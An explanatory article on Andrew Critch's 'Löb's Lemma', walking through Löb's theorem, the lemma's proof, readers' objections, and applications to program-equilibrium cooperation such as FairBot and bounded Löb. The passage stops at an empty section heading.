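# Löb's Lemma: Andrew Critch's simpler proof of Löb's theorem

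## What Löb's theorem says, and why Critch wanted an easier proof

Löb's theorem is a result in mathematical logic about what a formal theory of arithmetic can prove about its own proofs. The German mathematician Martin Löb published it in 1955. It is usually stated for Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the natural numbers: if PA proves "if p is provable in PA, then p", then PA proves p. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from it in a few lines, and researchers also use it to study how computer programs might reason about one another. The standard proof is short, but many people who can check every line still don't see why it works. In December 2022 the AI researcher Andrew Critch posted *Löb's Lemma*, a rearrangement of that proof, on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. The post separates the part of the argument that needs the theorem's hypothesis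 from the part that doesn't.

### How arithmetic can describe proofs

PA has axioms for zero, "plus one", addition, multiplication and induction. A proof in PA is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a mechanical rule. The main rule, modus ponens, lets us infer B from A and A → B ("if A, then B").

The variables of PA range only over numbers, so formulas and proofs must be coded as numbers before facts about them can be expressed in PA. Kurt Gödel introduced such a coding in 1931, giving each formula its own number. If the symbol 0 has the number 1 and the symbol = has the number 2, the string 0=0 can be coded as 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, with one prime for each position. Factorising 90 recovers the string. A proof is a list of strings, so it can have a code number too. Graham Priest (2021), in a review essay for *Inference*, remarks that the idea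 is familiar now that computers store programs as strings of 0s and 1s.

A machine can check whether a given list of formulas is a proof of a given formula. Gödel showed that arithmetic has a formula for the relation "n codes a proof of the formula with code m". PA proves this formula for each pair of numbers that stand in the relation and refutes it for each pair that don't. Adding "there is an n such that" to the front gives a formula expressing that the formula with code m has a proof. When m is the code of a sentence p, logicians abbreviate this as □p. The textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* warns that the notation is slightly misleading, because □p contains only the numeral for p's code, not p itself.

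The proofs also need the symbol ⊢, where ⊢ p means that PA proves p. This is a statement about PA, made from outside it in ordinary mathematical English, whereas □p is a sentence in the language of PA. For example, "⊢ 1+1=2" means that a proof of 1+1=2 exists, while "□(1+1=2)" is a long claim about numbers that is true because such a proof exists. A reader of *Löb's Lemma* who hadn't found this difference explained in two other introductions asked Critch about it, and Critch expanded the post's notation section in reply.

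The sign ⊢ applies to the whole line after it, so ⊢ □A → □□A means that PA proves the entire conditional. At least one reader was confused for a while because they thought it applied only to □A. A ⊢ B means that PA, with A added as an axiom, proves B.

### The four rules and the diagonal lemma

Critch's proofs use four facts about ⊢ and □.

- Necessitation: from ⊢ A, conclude ⊢ □A. If A has a proof, the proof has a code number, and PA can verify by calculation that this number codes a proof of A.
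- Internal necessitation: ⊢ □A → □□A. This is the reasoning behind necessitation, carried out inside PA.
- Box distributivity: ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Given a proof of A → B and a proof of A, write one after the other and add B as the last line.
- The deduction theorem: if A ⊢ B, then ⊢ A → B. Put "A →" in front of every line of the proof of B, and a little ordinary logic repairs the joins.

Only the second rule is laborious to prove. *The Unprovability of Consistency* estimates that the full proof takes about a dozen pages of "tedious tinkering" and refers the reader to George Boolos's *The Logic of Provability* for it. The first three rules are the Hilbert–Bernays–Löb conditions. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays first formulated them explicitly in a 1939 textbook, and Löb later streamlined them. Provability is not the only property that meets these conditions. The formula "x is the code of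 a sentence" also meets all three, since PA proves it of every sentence, and Löb's theorem holds trivially for that formula.

The self-reference comes from the diagonal lemma, which states that for any formula C(x) with one open slot, there is a sentence A such that PA proves A ↔ C(the code of A). To build A, we use a function diag that takes the code of a one-slot formula, writes the numeral for that code into the formula's slot, and returns the code of the resulting sentence. If n is the code of the formula C(diag(x)), then writing n into its slot gives the sentence C(diag(n)), which is A. Because diag(n) equals the code of A, A refers to itself through a calculation and doesn't need a word like "this".

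Gödel applied the construction to "x is not provable". For Löb's theorem one applies it to "if x is provable, then p", where p is any sentence one likes. This gives a sentence Ψ with

⊢ Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → p).

In English, Ψ is roughly "if this sentence is provable, then p". The whole proof depends on this auxiliary sentence, which is also most of what makes the proof hard to follow.

### The theorem and why it surprises

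Löb's theorem: if ⊢ □p → p, then ⊢ p.

The converse is trivial, because if PA proves p, it also proves that anything implies p. So PA proves □p → p for exactly those sentences p that it proves. This is surprising for a theory as strong as PA, because if its axioms are true, then everything it proves is true, and so is every sentence of the form □p → p. For example, the strengthened finite Ramsey theorem, a statement about finite sets, is true, but PA does not prove it. PA therefore does not prove even that the theorem would be true if it were provable in PA.

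Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem when p is 1=0. PA is consistent if it does not prove 1=0, so ¬□(1=0) expresses PA's consistency inside arithmetic. If PA proved ¬□(1=0), it would also prove □(1=0) → 1=0, because a conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false. By Löb's theorem, PA would then prove 1=0. Hence if PA is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency.

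Critch used the same case to answer a reader of *Löb's Lemma* who wondered why one couldn't replace "conclude" by → and ⊢ by □ throughout. Anyone who believes that PA is consistent believes that □(1=0) is false, and so accepts □(1=0) → 2=3. PA doesn't prove that conditional. If it did, it would also prove ¬□(1=0), since it refutes 2=3. A statement about provability can therefore be true without PA proving it, and using one symbol for both would hide the difference.

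Löb proved his theorem while answering a question that the American logician Leon Henkin asked in 1952, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* calls "deceptively simple". Gödel's sentence amounts to "I am not provable", and a consistent PA does not prove it. Henkin asked whether PA proves a sentence H that amounts to "I am provable", with ⊢ H ↔ □H. At first sight, H could be either true and provable or false and unprovable. Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on which formula one chooses to express provability. Löb showed that H is provable whenever the formula satisfies the three conditions above. Half of the equivalence is ⊢ □H → H, which is the theorem's hypothesis, so ⊢ H. *The Henkin Sentence* (Halbach and Visser, 2014) traces the line from this exchange to provability logic, which treats □ as an operator with its own axioms. Its characteristic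 axiom is Löb's theorem in a form that PA itself proves, □(□p → p) → □p. Robert Solovay showed in 1976 that the resulting system yields every general fact about provability in theories like PA.

Replacing "provable" with "true" in Ψ produces a paradox. The sentence becomes "if this sentence is true, then p", from which Haskell Curry derived an arbitrary p in 1942. Löb's *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (1955) notes that such a paradox does not use the word "not", so it can test for inconsistency even in systems without negation. PA avoids the paradox because □Ψ does not in general imply Ψ, whereas the truth of Ψ would. The hypothesis ⊢ □p → p supplies this kind of implication for the one sentence p, which is enough for Curry's argument to show that p is a theorem.

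Priest argues that if "prove" means something like "establish", then every instance of □p → p is true by the meaning of the word, and we should want an arithmetic that proves them all. Such theories exist, but they are inconsistent. Their logic gives up modus ponens so that a contradiction doesn't imply every sentence, and Löb's proof fails in them. It is unknown whether they prove Henkin's sentence. Most mathematicians would be reluctant to give up modus ponens, and Critch's post takes PA and its classical logic as given.

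### One long chain, and a cartoon

*The Unprovability of Consistency* sets out the usual proof in twelve numbered lines. The first introduces Ψ, and all but two of the later lines are about Ψ, its provability, or the provability of its provability. The proof first uses the hypothesis ⊢ □p → p at line 8 and concludes p at line 12. Priest's version differs slightly in the middle but has the same structure. Each step is easy, but the proof has no intermediate result with a meaning of its own, and the layout doesn't show how far the argument gets before it needs the hypothesis.

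In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and the founder of LessWrong, drew *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* with a collaborator named Marcello. It presents the proof in ten cartoon steps, so that readers might see the theorem's truth "at a glance". Yudkowsky was already thinking about AI, and noted that a system might run into trouble when it modifies itself if it can't trust a proof system just like itself.

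The guide includes a puzzle that is a good test of whether a reader understands ⊢ and □. Löb's theorem gives C whenever we have □C → C, so the deduction theorem seems to yield (□C → C) → C for every C. By ordinary logic, that would imply ¬□C → C, which means that any statement without a proof is true. Since there is no proof that 2=1, it would follow that 2=1.

Yudkowsky told commenters that an exact answer had to name one of the ten steps, and several general diagnoses in the comments did not. The faulty step is a use of necessitation. The proof of Löb's theorem starts from a PA proof of □C → C and later applies necessitation to a line derived from □C → C. If one instead adds □C → C to PA as an axiom, that line is a theorem of the enlarged theory, but □ still refers to proofs in PA alone, so necessitation no longer applies. C therefore does not follow from the added axiom, and the deduction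 theorem cannot be used.

### Critch's complaint

In *Open technical problem*, posted on 24 November 2022, Critch asked for a more intuitive, "Quinean" proof of the theorem, in which the proof refers to itself without any single sentence having to do so. He considered Yudkowsky's cartoon the best attempt so far, but "still quite confusing". He blamed Ψ, which is "pretty cumbersome" to handle and makes the reader work through nested implications.

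Critch informally reads the theorem as a claim about belief: if reasoners believe that believing a certain prophecy would make it come true, they will believe it. This matters outside logic, for example when two agents in a game each want to predict the other. If the first does so by simulating the second, it must simulate the second's simulation of the first, and so on without end. Critch calls this regress a metacognitive stack overflow, after the error a program produces when it calls itself too many times. An argument like Löb's lets both agents reach a conclusion about each other by proof instead of simulation, and Critch wants more people to understand how agents can avoid the regress. In another post, *Löbian emotional processing of emergent cooperation*, he reports that a couple of dozen people had asked whether human cooperation works in this way, and answers "probably sometimes".

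LessWrong's archive dates *Löb's Lemma* to 24 December 2022 (UTC), a month after the November post called for a Quinean proof. It doesn't meet that request, because it still uses Ψ, but Critch confines Ψ to a short preliminary result and keeps most of the fiddling out of the main proof.

A third post, *Löb's Theorem for implicit reasoning in natural language*, followed on 1 January 2023, according to the archive, so the link to it at the top of *Löb's Lemma* must have been added later. In it, Critch makes the same argument in plain English, with "it is implicit that" in place of □. A host sends the message "If you're implicitly invited to the party, then you're invited", and the guest works out that the invitation stands by reasoning about a sentence built like Ψ. Critch cautions that this is not a theorem about people, who may accept every premise and remain unconvinced. The post is of practical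 interest because AI systems that reason in ordinary language could come to complete arguments of this form without any formal logic.

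## The lemma, the six-line proof and readers' objections

Löb's Lemma is about the auxiliary sentence Ψ, which amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then p". For any sentences Ψ and p with ⊢ Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → p), the lemma states that

⊢ □Ψ ↔ □p.

In other words, PA proves that Ψ has a proof if and only if p has one. Critch's intuition in *Löb's Lemma* is that Ψ has very little content apart from the p at its end, so proving Ψ should be equivalent to proving p. The lemma holds for every p, true or false, and doesn't need the theorem's hypothesis ⊢ □p → p.

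### Both directions of the lemma

The theorem needs only the forward direction, ⊢ □Ψ → □p. To prove it, Critch adds □Ψ to PA as a temporary axiom and derives □p:

1. □Ψ ⊢ □□Ψ, by internal necessitation.
2. □Ψ ⊢ □(□Ψ → p), by box distributivity, since Ψ implies □Ψ → p.
3. □Ψ ⊢ □p, by box distributivity from lines 1 and 2.
4. ⊢ □Ψ → □p, by the deduction theorem.

Line 2 combines several steps. The definition of Ψ gives ⊢ Ψ → (□Ψ → p). Necessitation puts a box around this conditional, and box distributivity then gives ⊢ □Ψ → □(□Ψ → p).

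Suppose Ψ has a proof. Checking that proof inside arithmetic gives a proof of "Ψ is provable". Since Ψ is equivalent to "if Ψ is provable, then p", this conditional also has a proof. Combining the two proofs gives a proof of p.

The backward direction is easier and doesn't use internal necessitation at all:

1. ⊢ p → (□Ψ → p), a tautology, because a conditional is true whenever its "then" part is.
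2. ⊢ □p → □(□Ψ → p), by necessitation and box distributivity.
3. ⊢ □(□Ψ → p) → □Ψ, by the same two rules, since □Ψ → p implies Ψ.
4. ⊢ □p → □Ψ, from lines 2 and 3.

### The theorem in six lines

Now suppose that ⊢ □p → p, and let Ψ be the sentence that the diagonal lemma supplies for p.

1. ⊢ □Ψ → □p, by Löb's Lemma.
2. ⊢ □p → p. **This is the hypothesis.**
3. ⊢ □Ψ → p, from lines 1 and 2.
4. ⊢ Ψ, because Ψ is equivalent to line 3.
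5. ⊢ □Ψ, by necessitation.
6. ⊢ p, from lines 3 and 5.

The proof uses the hypothesis only at line 2. Without it, the proof stops at line 1, which shows that p is provable if Ψ is, but gives no reason to think that Ψ is provable. Line 2 removes the box from p, and the result is equivalent to Ψ.

Critch calls the backward direction "handy" but doesn't use it here. It does help to explain what Ψ is. Since □Ψ and □p are provably equivalent, we can replace one by the other in the definition of Ψ, which gives

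⊢ Ψ ↔ (□p → p).

So the auxiliary sentence Ψ is provably equivalent to □p → p, which Löb's theorem assumes PA proves. Boxing both sides of this equivalence gives ⊢ □Ψ ↔ □(□p → p), and combining this with the lemma gives ⊢ □(□p → p) → □p, the form of Löb's theorem that PA itself proves.

### Gödel's sentence as a special case

If p is 1=0, which PA refutes, then □Ψ → p is equivalent in PA to ¬□Ψ. The definition of Ψ becomes ⊢ Ψ ↔ ¬□Ψ, so Ψ is Gödel's sentence, "I am not provable". The lemma becomes ⊢ □Ψ ↔ □(1=0), meaning that Gödel's sentence is provable if and only if PA is inconsistent.

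One direction is immediate, because an inconsistent theory proves everything. *Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2023) points out that the other direction is half of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, carried out inside arithmetic. Ordinary mathematical reasoning shows that if PA proves Gödel's sentence, then PA is inconsistent, and by the lemma, PA proves this implication too.

When p is 1=0, the equivalence Ψ ↔ (□p → p) becomes Ψ ↔ ¬□(1=0). Gödel's self-referential sentence Ψ is therefore provably equivalent to the statement that PA is consistent.

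### The same six lines as a party invitation

In Critch's plain-English version, p means "you're invited to the party" and □ means "it's implicit that". Something is implicit if it follows from things you know. Line 2 comes from the host's message. Ψ is the sentence "If this sentence is implicit, then you're invited to the party."

| Line | In PA | At the party |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | ⊢ □Ψ → □p | If Ψ is implicit, then you're implicitly invited. |
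| 2 | ⊢ □p → p | If you're implicitly invited, then you're invited (the host's message). |
| 3 | ⊢ □Ψ → p | If Ψ is implicit, then you're invited. |
| 4 | ⊢ Ψ | Line 3 is just Ψ, so Ψ holds. |
| 5 | ⊢ □Ψ | All of this followed from things you know, so Ψ is implicit. |
| 6 | ⊢ p | You're invited. |

A reader of Critch's draft complained that people mostly use "implicit" for things that nobody has made explicit. Critch kept the wider sense, which also covers things that have been made explicit, and compared it to "mammal", which people mostly use for non-human animals although it includes humans. The argument needs the wider sense at line 5, because by then you have worked out Ψ explicitly and could no longer call it implicit in the narrower sense.

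Line 5 also depends on you knowing the host's message. In the puzzle from Yudkowsky's cartoon guide, necessitation failed because □ did not cover the added axiom. At the party, □ covers whatever follows from what you know, including the message.

This broad reading of □ causes another problem. Whatever follows from known facts is true, so a thoughtful guest might accept "if it's implicit that X, then X" for every X, without hearing from any host. The six lines would then prove that the guest is invited to every party, and also that the guest is invited to none. PA avoids this problem because it doesn't prove □p → p for every p. The party argument seems to need a similar restriction, with the guest accepting the principle only for this one invitation.

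Critch cautions that the argument is not a theorem about people, because human thinking is not perfectly rational in any precisely defined sense. The difficulty with accepting the principle for every X would remain even for a perfectly rational guest.

### Is the deduction theorem allowed?

The philosopher Tristan Haze asked why Critch can use the deduction theorem, since it appears to fail in standard modal logics such as K and S5, where □ usually means "necessarily". From the assumption P, necessitation gives □P, and the deduction theorem then gives P → □P. If □ means "provable in PA", this would mean that every true statement is provable in PA.

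Critch replied that using the deduction theorem is fine, since it is a fact about PA and about propositional logic, but that Haze was right about combining it with necessitation. Necessitation does not in general apply once we add an axiom X to PA. In Critch's counterexample, X and Y are both ¬□(1=0). PA with X added proves Y, since Y is X. If necessitation applied, it would also prove □Y, the statement that PA alone proves its own consistency.

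That can't be right if PA's axioms are true. PA proves Gödel's second theorem in the form "if PA proves its own consistency, then PA is inconsistent". So PA with X added would prove □(1=0), which contradicts X. The enlarged theory would be inconsistent even though all its axioms are true. PA does prove a weaker claim, that Y follows from PA together with X.

Critch added a warning to the post that X ⊢ □A does not follow from X ⊢ A. The proof of the lemma avoids this inference, since its forward half applies necessitation only to the definition of Ψ, which PA proves without any assumption. Internal necessitation and box distributivity are theorems of PA for all A and B, so they remain available whatever assumptions we add.

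Logicians had already had the same dispute. Negri (2011), in *Does the deduction theorem fail for modal logic?*, defends a version of necessitation that applies only when the premise doesn't depend on assumptions. Critch's warning amounts to the same restriction. With this restriction, the deduction theorem holds in its usual form. Negri compares it to the restriction on generalising in ordinary logic, where assuming that x is even doesn't let us conclude that every number is even.

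Another reader found the deduction theorem unnecessary as well as confusing. It moves a formula from the left of ⊢ to the right, which the proof requires only because an earlier step had moved it the other way, without any stated rule. The reader kept everything on the right:

1. ⊢ □Ψ → □(□Ψ → p), from the definition of Ψ, as before.
2. ⊢ □(□Ψ → p) → (□□Ψ → □p), by box distributivity.
3. ⊢ □Ψ → (□□Ψ → □p), from lines 1 and 2.
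4. ⊢ □Ψ → □□Ψ, by internal necessitation.
5. ⊢ □Ψ → □p, from lines 3 and 4.

Critch agreed that this works but kept the deduction theorem because assuming A, proving B and then dropping the assumption seemed more intuitive and saved a lot of parentheses. The expanded notes on notation satisfied the reader, who then supplied the missing justification for the earlier move. If PA proves A → B, so does PA with A added; that theory also proves A, so it proves B. The objection changes only how the proof is presented, but it shows that Haze's worry is avoidable, since the five lines above never add an axiom to PA.

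### Curry's paradox, weakened

A third reader noticed that the six-line proof uses only the forward direction, and suggested remembering that direction through Curry's paradox. Curry's sentence is "if this sentence is true, then p". If it is true, then p is true. That conditional is the sentence itself, so the sentence is true and p follows. With provability in place of truth, the first step becomes "if Ψ is provable, then p is provable", or □Ψ → □p. This is weaker than Ψ, which is equivalent to □Ψ → p, with no box on the p. The theorem's hypothesis, □p → p, supplies the missing step from □p to p.

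This seems the best short explanation of why the lemma and the hypothesis have separate roles in the proof. Priest's essay in *Inference* had already compared the two arguments in 2021, noting that both rely on contraction, a rule that turns A → (A → B) into A → B. In the lemma, contraction corresponds to using the assumption □Ψ twice, once to obtain □□Ψ and once to obtain □(□Ψ → p). The Open Logic Project, a free logic textbook, also connects the two arguments. It derives "Santa Claus exists" from a Curry sentence and explains that replacing "is true" with "is derivable" gives the proof of Löb's theorem.

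Arbital's *Proof of Löb's theorem*, from an online collection of mathematical explanations, gives a reason why PA doesn't prove □p → p for every p. PA's axioms also hold in structures that contain "nonstandard" numbers, which are larger than all the ordinary ones. In such a structure, a nonstandard number may satisfy the formula for coding a proof of p even though its "proof" has infinitely many steps. This means □p can hold there while p fails. PA's theorems hold in every structure where its axioms do, so □p → p is not a theorem for such a p.

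### How much of this is new

Critch's proof uses the same steps as the standard proof. The part that needs the hypothesis takes five lines both in the textbook proof in *The Unprovability of Consistency* and in Critch's, where it is lines 2 to 6. Critch's full proof has ten lines, four for the forward lemma and six for the theorem, and would be longer if line 2 of the lemma were written out. It is therefore not much shorter than the standard proof, though it is easier to take in. Arbital's version states the hypothesis at the start but doesn't use it until after deriving □Ψ → □p. *Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems*, published a few months after Critch's post, covers that formula in one paragraph and introduces the hypothesis in the next.

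At least one earlier work probably stated the forward half as a separate lemma. Andrei Popescu and Dmitriy Traytel wrote *An Abstract Formalization of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* in the proof assistant Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof. One of its files, *Theory Loeb*, contains a lemma, P_L, that is ⊢ □Ψ → □p without the hypothesis. Popescu and Traytel describe it as generalising the main lemma behind Gödel's second theorem, which is the case p = (1=0). To get from Gödel's proofs to Löb's, they replace "not" with "implies p" throughout. Their library existed by September 2020, when they published *From Abstract to Concrete Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, which builds on it.

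Critch's additions are mostly expository. He names the lemma, gives an intuition about the content of Ψ, and adds the converse that completes the equivalence. That is a reasonable contribution for a post that aims to make a known theorem easier to grasp. Not every reader thought the split helped, and one objected that it hides a fixed-point computation in the proof.

### Where the hard work lies

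Critch's post assumes the rules for □ and the existence of Ψ. Bailitis, Kirst and Forster (2025), in *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Rocq*, describe the step from these to Löb's theorem as an "abstract argument". This step is a small part of the whole, as an Isabelle proof shows. Bailitis (2024), in *Löb's Theorem*, proved the theorem in Isabelle in about 100 lines, 60 for the proof itself and 40 for supporting lemmas. The Isabelle proof follows the standard order, deriving □Ψ → □p before it uses the hypothesis.

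Those 100 lines rest on Lawrence Paulson's formalisation of both incompleteness theorems, which supplies the diagonal lemma and the facts about provability. Paulson's *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (2021), which first appeared in a journal in 2015, puts the total at nearly 12,400 lines, with about 4,600 for the second theorem. Paulson used a theory of finite sets instead of PA because it makes coding formulas easier. The part of the argument that Critch rearranges therefore corresponds to less than one per cent of the complete formal proof.

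Once the coding was in place, the diagonal lemma took Paulson only 25 lines of "tricky reasoning". Internal necessitation took far more work. It doesn't follow from necessitation, although it looks like the same rule moved inside the theory, and it is too specific to prove directly by induction. Paulson proved more generally that α → □α holds for a class of formulas α that includes every sentence of the form □A. The induction passes through formulas with variables, so it needs codes in which some variables stand for the values of others. Proofs about sequences, substitution and similar operations took over 2,800 lines, and one base case, about one set being a member of another, took nearly 340. Paulson spent about four months on the second theorem after finishing the first, much of it on misunderstandings of what Paulson calls "this perplexing material".

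Bailitis, Kirst and Forster looked for a less tedious route in Rocq, another proof assistant. They assumed as an axiom that PA can represent every function on the natural numbers that is definable in Rocq. This gives them the diagonal lemma and Gödel's first theorem without most of the coding. The axiom is too weak for Löb's theorem because it only guarantees facts about individual numbers, while box distributivity and internal necessitation are claims about all proofs. For example, it guarantees that PA can prove, for each particular n, that the formula representing "plus one" takes n to n+1, but not that PA can prove the single statement that this holds for all n. The team then defined a provability formula by hand and proved necessitation and box distributivity for it, the latter in about 400 lines. In June 2025 they still listed internal necessitation as future work.

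## What the theorem does for cooperating programs and self-trusting agents

Critch's post on Löb's Lemma doesn't mention any applications. Critch's companion posts and papers connect Löb's theorem to cooperation. Other researchers' work, some of it much older than the post, connects the theorem to agents that build their own successors.

### Two programs that read each other

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses payoffs of 2 for each player if both cooperate and 1 for each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so classical game theory predicts that both will defect if they play only once.

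This changes if the players submit programs that can read each other's code before choosing. The simplest cooperative program cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Two copies cooperate, and neither player could gain by submitting a different program. But adding a comment to one copy's code is enough to make the other defect.

Mihály Bárász and five co-authors studied a less fragile program, FairBot, in 2014. FairBot cooperates exactly when it can prove in PA that its opponent cooperates with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although it seems they should get stuck because each needs a proof about the other first. Critch put a version of this problem to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and none of them got it right at first, nor did Critch himself.

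Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second", and let B be "the second FairBot cooperates with the first". PA can prove what each program's code does, so ⊢ A ↔ □B and ⊢ B ↔ □A. Let E be A ∧ B, "both cooperate".

1. ⊢ □E → (□A ∧ □B), by necessitation and box distributivity, since E implies both A and B.
2. ⊢ (□A ∧ □B) → (B ∧ A), from the programs' code.
3. ⊢ □E → E, from lines 1 and 2.

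Line 3 is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem, so ⊢ E. In the six-line proof, Ψ becomes the sentence "if this sentence is provable, both cooperate". Löb's Lemma gives ⊢ □Ψ → □E. Combining this with line 3 gives ⊢ □Ψ → E, and E follows as before.

PA therefore proves that both programs cooperate. Each program's search finds a proof of the other's cooperation, and both do in fact cooperate.

The lemma would give □Ψ → □E for any sentence E. Only line 3 depends on the programs' code, so the lemma separates a general fact about proofs from the facts about these two programs. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) made the same division in words four months before Critch posted the lemma. Its informal summary first shows that if Ψ is verifiable then so is cooperation, "without using any facts about the agents' strategies" except their ability to find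 proofs, and then brings in the strategies.

If the two FairBots are exact copies, A and B are the same sentence, and the code gives ⊢ A ↔ □A. A is then Henkin's sentence, "I am provable". Löb proved his theorem to settle whether that sentence is provable.

FairBot also avoids exploitation, which means it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. It cooperates only after finding a proof in PA that the opponent cooperates, so the opponent does cooperate, provided that PA proves only true statements about what programs do. PA can't prove in general that FairBot avoids exploitation. For example, PA proves that a program that always defects doesn't cooperate, so FairBot would cooperate with that program only if PA were inconsistent. Since PA doesn't prove its own consistency, it doesn't prove that FairBot defects against this program, even though it does.

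### Searches that must stop

FairBot as defined above may search for a proof forever, so it is impractical. Critch's 2016 preprint, published in a journal in 2019, replaces it with FairBot_k, which defects if it finds no proof of at most k characters. This change requires a version of Löb's theorem that accounts for proof length.

Let S be PA or a similar system that writes numbers in binary, and let □_n X mean "S proves X with at most n characters". Critch's bounded theorem concerns a statement p(k) about a number k. Suppose that S proves

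□_f(k) p(k) → p(k)

for all large k, where f is a computable function. If f grows fast enough, then S proves p(k) for all k above some threshold. How fast depends on how much longer a proof becomes when S has to verify it. If the length grows only in proportion, f has to grow faster than the logarithm of k.

The proof follows the one for Löb's theorem, with a proof-length limit on each box. Critch chooses a function g that grows more slowly than f but faster than log k, and uses a sentence Ψ(k) equivalent to □_g(k) Ψ(k) → p(k). Turning a proof of Ψ(k) into a proof of p(k) takes some extra characters, which f is large enough to allow. This gives a bounded form of the lemma, □_g(k) Ψ(k) → □_f(k) p(k). The hypothesis lets us replace □_f(k) p(k) with p(k), which gives Ψ(k), so S proves Ψ(k) for all large k in a single proof of fixed length. To get a proof for a particular k, we add a line that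 substitutes k, which takes about log k characters. That fits within g(k), so □_g(k) Ψ(k) holds and p(k) follows.

For two copies of FairBot_k, p(k) is "FairBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k" and f(k) is k, so they cooperate once k is large enough. Critch extends this result to pairs of different programs, provided each one cooperates whenever a proof of its opponent's cooperation exists within a limit that grows with k and with the length of the opponent's code. The two programs can be written in different programming languages.

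Critch and colleagues call the bounded program DUPOC(k), for "defect unless proof of cooperation". They asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the program would do against a copy of itself, and gave them around five minutes to discuss it. About 95% expected the search to end without finding a proof and the program to defect.

The theorem can lead to mutual cooperation or mutual defection, depending on which prediction the programs are built to fulfil. The paper also defines CUPOD(k), which cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will defect. CUPOD(10) cooperates even with a program that always defects, because the proof doesn't fit into ten characters. But for large k, two copies of CUPOD(k) defect against each other. Finding such a proof would make them defect, and the bounded version of Löb's theorem then implies that such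 a proof exists.

### A gap, and a proof in Lean

The published proof of the bounded theorem had a gap. Levine (2026) reports in the survey *Math for AI Safety* that the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Sol found it while checking a list of open problems. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in July 2026. Levine doesn't describe the gap, but mentions an "internal domination" that the theorem requires, which probably refers to the growth of f. The 2016 proof uses the fact that the extra characters fit within f(k) for large k to conclude that S proves the bounded lemma. That step requires S to be able to prove that f grows fast enough, not just that f does so.

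The following example shows why S must be able to prove that f keeps growing. Let f(k) be k, unless S has a proof of 1=0 with at most k characters, in which case f(k) is 0. From this definition, S can prove that no proof of 1=0 has at most f(k) characters. Either no such proof has at most k characters, or f(k) is 0 and every proof is longer than that. So S proves □_f(k) (1=0) → 1=0 for every k. If S is consistent, f(k) is always k, which grows fast enough, and the theorem as first stated would imply that S proves 1=0. The corrected theorem doesn't apply, because S can't prove that f keeps growing without proving its own consistency.

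Two copies of FairBot_k should be unaffected, since f(k) is k and S can easily prove how fast that grows. The result for different programs also requires S to be able to prove a second inequality of the same kind, about how the limit grows with the length of the opponent's code.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) have now proved the case of identical programs in Lean, another proof assistant, in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. They take S to be PA with two extra constants for the actions. They prove bounded Löb for f(k) = k and deduce that two copies of DUPOC(k) cooperate for all sufficiently large k.

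The formalisation has about 159,000 lines, most of them written by language-model agents. About 96,000 lines go into a bounded form of internal necessitation, which Paulson also struggled with. Critch and colleagues had assumed that S can verify a proof of length n with a proof of length proportional to n. Duclaux and colleagues instead prove a polynomial bound of degree 16. This bound is enough because the argument applies it only to proofs that are very short compared with k.

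They also worked through several questions that the 2022 paper had left open, including what DUPOC(k) does against CUPOD(k). Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC(k) defects and CUPOD(k) cooperates, and saw that a symmetry argument would nearly prove it. The two programs are mirror images, except that the proof system may treat "cooperate" and "defect" differently.

Duclaux and colleagues removed this obstacle by choosing an S with an axiom that makes the two action constants 0 and 1 without fixing which is which. Exchanging the constants therefore turns any proof into another proof of the same length. DUPOC(k) then finds its proof exactly when CUPOD(k) does, so they always choose opposite actions. Since DUPOC(k) never cooperates with a defector, only the conjectured outcome remains. The result holds for every k, but the argument depends on the symmetry of this particular S.

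DIMCID(k) defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Another result is that, for large k, it defects against every program. This refutes a published example. Critch and colleagues gave as an easy exercise that DIMCID(k) cooperates with a program that always cooperates. To see why it defects, suppose there is a short proof that it does. Then "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" is also provable, because its "if" part is provably false, and so DIMCID(k) defects. This holds whatever the opponent does and is the hypothesis of bounded Löb, which then implies that DIMCID(k) defects for large k. It follows that DUPOC(k) and DIMCID(k) defect against each other for large k, which settles another open problem.

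Two further problems have only partial answers. CIMCIC(k) cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Its outcome against CUPOD(k) is still unknown. The 2022 paper also posed the problem of constructing a bounded version of PrudentBot, a program that defects against unconditional cooperators. Duclaux and colleagues constructed one but could not determine whether it cooperates with itself.

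Both cases depend on how long a proof S needs to show that a search fails. When a search for a proof of up to n symbols fails, S can always prove this, because the search is finite. But another program may need that proof to fit within about n symbols as well. The simplest example is the statement that no proof of up to n symbols ends in a contradiction. S proves this for each n, but nobody knows whether it can do so in about n symbols. Of the 78 pairings in the team's main table, 69 have a definite outcome and nine depend on questions of this kind.

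### How long is the proof?

None of these results gives a usable value of k for Löbian cooperation. Levine poses the open problem of how many symbols the shortest proof of P might need, given a k-symbol proof of □P → P. A polynomial bound with explicit constants would give a k that suffices for cooperation, whereas the current argument shows only that one exists. Levine suggests starting with an explicit threshold for two copies of FairBot_k, or with a weak proof system in which one could find the smallest k that produces cooperation by running the search.

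Search time is a separate problem, because trying every string in alphabetical order takes time exponential in the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues answer that the search order doesn't affect the theorem, so programs could try the known proof of mutual cooperation first and finish almost immediately. This works best when the designers already know what sort of opponent to expect, and Critch and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between speed and flexibility.

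### An agent that builds its successor

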